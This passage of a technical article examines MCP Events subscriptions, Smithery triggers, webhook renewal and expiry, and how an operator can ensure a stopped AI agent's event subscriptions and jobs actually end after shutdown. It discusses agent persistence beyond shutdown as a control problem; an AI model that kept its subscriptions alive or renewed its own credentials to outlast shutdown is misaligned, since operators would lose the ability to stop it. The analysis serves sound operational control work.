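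This suits an operator very well. If Monday's agent had received all its notifications this way, killing the client at noon would have left no backlog and no subscription still waiting to expire. A notification couldn't have restarted the agent either, because these notifications go only to a running client.

She has to kill the program that holds the connection, which may not be the one she thinks of as the agent. Many agents run inside a harness, a program that passes messages between the language model and its tools. If she cancels only the agent's current task, the harness can keep the stream open. Cutting the connection from the server's side may not work either, because MCP allows a client to reconnect after an unexpected disconnection.

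The design also can't serve an agent that is supposed to sleep until something happens. Another program has to store that agent's request while the agent is off, so the operator again has to look for subscriptions that outlast the agent.

### Three ways to deliver an event

MCP Events is meant to notify clients of changes in the services behind MCP servers. *The dream of real-time MCP (and what stands in the way)* (Shapiro, 2026) describes three ways for a client to learn of these changes: polling, webhooks and streaming. With streaming, the client opens a long-lived connection and receives events as they happen.

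Shapiro works at Sanity, which makes software for editing and publishing content, and tried two of the three. For streaming, Sanity connected its editor to Pi, an open-source harness. In the demonstration, an agent is restocking an online shop when a person opens a product description and starts typing. The agent receives an event about the edit, waits for the person to finish, then continues.

That example complicates the case for letting subscriptions end. If an operator cut off the stream but left the agent running, the agent would no longer detect that somebody was typing and might overwrite the text. Ending notifications is safe when the agent has stopped too, but an agent that is still working needs some of them to avoid interfering with people.

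For webhooks, Shapiro used ChatGPT, which can receive MCP events in some of its chats and in Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Sanity ran an MCP server on a local machine and set up a ChatGPT "watcher" to act as a personal shopper. When the price of a blouse rose from $148 to $248, the watcher reported that the outfit was now over budget.

In that arrangement, OpenAI runs the receiver and presumably the system that renews the subscription, so closing the browser would probably not end the watcher's subscription. Sanity could still have stopped the events immediately by shutting down its MCP server, which they had to pass through.

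### A final proposal that can still change

The official specification of MCP Events is proposal SEP-3415, according to the charter of the responsible Model Context Protocol working group. Shapiro called it a draft on 30 October 2026, but the Model Context Protocol index of proposals now lists it as Final.

The "Final" status applies more to the proposal than to the extension. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, an accepted extension normally enters a Beta stage, in which its maintainers may still make changes that break existing software. It becomes Stable only after developers have built independent client and server implementations that work together, along with a scenario for testing whether software follows the extension's rules. Each extension is off until a developer turns it on, and an MCP programming kit need not support any of them. An operator therefore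 can't assume that an agent's MCP servers offer events, or that those that do follow the Events rules.

SEP-3415 keeps the three delivery methods from the earlier proposal. It is less certain whether webhooks still require renewal, because Shapiro's summary of the methods doesn't mention expiry and Smithery's guides follow the earlier proposal. With any other implementation, the operator should check whether the server's reply to a subscribe request includes an expiry time.

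### How a Smithery trigger expires

Smithery calls these subscriptions triggers and still labels them a preview. Smithery's *Triggers* explains them to subscribers, and a companion guide for people who build MCP servers is also called *Triggers*. Suppose an app needs to know when anyone edits a page in a Notion workspace:

1. The app sends a subscribe request through Smithery. It gives the name of the event, the workspace, the receiver's address and a secret for signing notifications.
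2. Smithery passes the address and the secret unchanged to the MCP server for Notion.
3. The server uses the credentials for that connection to register a webhook with Notion.
4. The server returns an identifier and an expiry time, in a field named refreshBefore.
5. When someone edits a page, the server sends a signed message straight to the receiver. Smithery takes no part in delivery.
6. Before the expiry time, the app sends the same subscribe request again, and the server returns a later time.

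If the app stops sending the request, the subscription expires, and the server should remove its webhook from Notion. The app can unsubscribe sooner but doesn't have to. Smithery calls this soft state.

The server's author chooses the subscription's term. Smithery's guide recommends matching it to how long the server can hold soft state and gives 30 minutes as an example, but it sets no maximum, so a server that granted a month would apparently still comply. The subscriber can't ask for a shorter term because the subscribe request has no field for one. Compulsory renewal therefore guarantees only that the subscription has some end date, and an operator must check `refreshBefore` to find it.

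Unlike Nylas, Smithery leaves renewal to the customer's app, so a trigger lapses if that app stops. But the app could be a scheduled job rather than the agent.

Turning off the receiver doesn't seem to prevent renewal. The earlier proposal included a way to verify the receiver's address, but Smithery hasn't implemented it, and its guides don't describe testing the receiver when the app renews. In WebSub, by contrast, the receiver has to return a random string at each renewal.

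Unlike on Graph, a renewal can't move a trigger to a different receiver. The server identifies a trigger by the receiver's address, the account behind the connection, the event name and details such as the workspace. If all four match, the server extends the existing trigger. A request with a new address creates a second trigger, and the first expires on its original schedule. Two programs that share an account and a receiver can therefore keep the same trigger alive, and an operator would have to stop both to let it expire.

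### The price of half an hour

An app that renews a 30-minute trigger every 15 minutes sends 96 requests a day. For 10,000 triggers, that comes to 960,000 requests a day, or about 11 per second. The same number of seven-day subscriptions, renewed halfway through their term, would need about 2,857 requests a day.

The short term also means that all the app's triggers expire if it loses its connection for half an hour. The app can create them again when it reconnects, but Smithery starts each new trigger from the moment it's created and can't replay what happened in between.

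The lack of replay is an advantage for an operator because a restarted agent that subscribes again gets only new events from its trigger. The agent may still catch up by other means if it has permission to read the underlying data. Sanity's system, for example, keeps a history that an agent can poll for everything that has changed since its last check.

However, the operator gets no confirmation when a trigger lapses. Smithery has not implemented the earlier proposal's "gap" and "terminated" messages or its delivery status report, so the operator has to rely on the expiry time or watch the receiver.

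Deliveries can also arrive late. An MCP server retries a failed delivery, waiting longer each time, and Smithery doesn't specify when it must stop. Receivers should reject any message with a timestamp more than about five minutes old, but the server has to put a new timestamp on every retry so that receivers accept it. The timestamp check therefore won't stop a restarted receiver from accepting an event that happened before the shutdown.

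### Is a list of live subscriptions necessary?

On Smithery, an MCP client's events/list request returns the kinds of event that a server offers. No request returns the active subscriptions.

There is a reasonable case for not providing a list of subscriptions. Any list would be out of date within half an hour, and an abandoned trigger disappears whether or not anyone has found it. An app that loses its records can subscribe again. This might create a duplicate on Graph, but here the server recognises the repeated request. The server's developer also does not have to decide who may see whose subscriptions.

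This argument covers only abandoned triggers. If the operator waits 30 minutes after the shutdown, the only triggers left are those that some program is still renewing. Waiting longer won't remove them. The list is most useful then, because it contains only the triggers she most needs to find.

She could discover such a trigger by watching the receiver if she controls it, but not if the agent registered an address elsewhere. Graph gives Global Administrators a list of subscriptions that includes each one's receiver address, but Smithery has no equivalent.

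Deleting a trigger early is also difficult without a list. The unsubscribe request requires the event name, the receiver's address and the exact details of the original request, and it doesn't accept the trigger's identifier instead. An operator who found a notification in the receiver's log would have the identifier, the event name and the address. But the sample notification in Smithery's guide identifies only the edited page and not the workspace, which she would also need. She might find it in the agent's settings.

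She also can't safely test a guess by subscribing, because the request renews the trigger for another term if it exists and creates it if it doesn't. An unsubscribe request is a better way to try likely combinations, although Smithery's guide doesn't specify whether the reply shows that a trigger was there.

The server could provide a list with little extra work, because it already has to store each trigger's account, event, address, secret and expiry time to match repeated requests and sign notifications. It could show an administrator everything except the secret, as Graph does. A log of expired triggers would also help, since someone investigating an incident an hour later may need to know where the agent's notifications went.

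The same difficulty affects MCP tasks, which let a server carry out a long job while the client checks on its progress. The July release moved tasks into an extension and removed the request for listing them. A client now needs a task's handle, the identifier the server issued for it. If an operator kills an agent and loses its handles, she can't use MCP to find out which of the agent's jobs are still running on the server. Zhu and Wang would count each of those jobs as a carrier of the agent's authority, and letting a subscription expire would not end any of them.

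### A seven-day subscription behind a 30-minute one

To report new mail, an MCP server might hold a seven-day Gmail watch and pass its events to subscribers whose triggers last 30 minutes. Suppose the agent's app renews its trigger just before noon on Monday, and the operator stops the app at noon. What happens next depends on the server:

| What the server does when the trigger expires | Server stops forwarding events | Gmail watch ends |
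|---|---|---|
| Deletes the watch | Monday, 12:30 | Monday, 12:30, or a few minutes later |
| Stops renewing the watch but doesn't delete it | Monday, 12:30 | By 12:30 the following Monday |
| Keeps renewing the watch | Monday, 12:30 | Never |

If the trigger's term is T₁ and the term of the subscription behind it is T₂, the longest wait is T₁ with clean-up and T₁ + T₂ without it. Here, the longest wait is 30 minutes with clean-up and 7 days 30 minutes without it. The worst case in the second row occurs if the server renews the watch just before the trigger expires. With the watch renewed daily and the trigger every 15 minutes, the average wait without clean-up is 6.5 days plus 22.5 minutes.

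If the service behind the server is GitHub, whose webhooks never expire, T₂ has no limit.

A leftover watch is less dangerous than a leftover trigger if the server forwards the events, because the agent's receiver gets nothing after 12:30. But Google would still be sending notifications about the user's mailbox to whoever runs the server, days after the user thought the agent was gone.

Smithery's guide for server authors is inconsistent about whether the MCP server forwards events. Its diagram shows events passing through the server, and the rule that the server must sign every message makes sense only if they do. But the guide also tells the author to register "an upstream webhook pointing at `delivery.url`", which is the subscriber's address. If an author followed that instruction literally, the service would send events directly to the receiver.

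The server would then be unable to hold back events once the trigger expired. If it also failed to remove the webhook, the receiver could keep getting events for as long as the service behind the server allowed. A receiver that checks signatures should reject these events because they wouldn't carry the signature it expects, but one that accepts any message could restart the agent.

### How clean-up can fail

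Smithery requires servers to remove the webhook behind an expired trigger. Smithery also says it sends the server an unsubscribe request when the app stops renewing, which gives the server a second prompt to remove the webhook. In either case, the server must still have a record of the webhook and permission to delete it.

Smithery's guide says that a server that loses its subscriptions in a restart should create a new one when the app next renews. This works well for the app, but the server has probably also lost its record of the webhook it registered for the old subscription, and it will register another. If the service's webhooks never expire, each restart could leave one more behind. The server's developer can prevent this by storing the webhook's identifier on disk, or by having the server list its own webhooks at startup and delete any it has no record of.

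The operator may also revoke the permission herself. If she revokes the agent's access to Google at 12:05, the server can no longer use those credentials at 12:30 to end a Drive channel, which then stays open until its term of up to a week ends. She should unsubscribe or let the triggers expire before she revokes access, as when she deletes subscriptions herself, unless the agent is doing serious harm.

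If two of a server's customers have triggers for the same mailbox and the server uses one watch for both, it can't delete the watch when the first trigger expires. It has to count the triggers that depend on each watch and delete the watch when the count reaches zero. A miscount can leave the watch in place after every trigger has expired, or cut off a customer who is still using it.

The working group's charter calls for tests that check whether software follows the rules for events. A subscriber could easily test expiry by creating a trigger, not renewing it, causing an event after the expiry time and seeing whether a notification arrives. This test would not detect a watch left running on the service behind the server, because the subscriber would receive no notification whether or not the watch had ended. To check that, the tester would also need access to that service.

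### The key that renews and the credentials that clean up

When a trigger expires, the connection it depended on remains. The app identifies itself to Smithery with an API key, a long-lived password for software, while the connection has separate credentials for Notion or Google. Any program that still has the key could presumably recreate the trigger with one request.

Because of this separation, the operator can cancel the API key at noon and leave the connection's credentials in place. A scheduled job she overlooked should then fail the next time it tries to renew, and the triggers expire by 12:30. The server still has permission to remove the subscriptions behind them, and she can revoke the credentials afterwards. On Gmail or Drive, the same grant usually covers both renewing and stopping a subscription, so she can't revoke the ability to renew without also losing the ability to stop.

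Cancelling the key requires her to know that something has gone wrong. A key that expired by itself would remove that condition, provided that a person or a separate control system, and not the agent, issued each new one. The agent's software could then renew its triggers only until the current key expired. With a one-day key and 30-minute triggers, an agent that everyone had forgotten would stop receiving events within 24 hours and 30 minutes of its last key being issued, even if its renewal software never failed.
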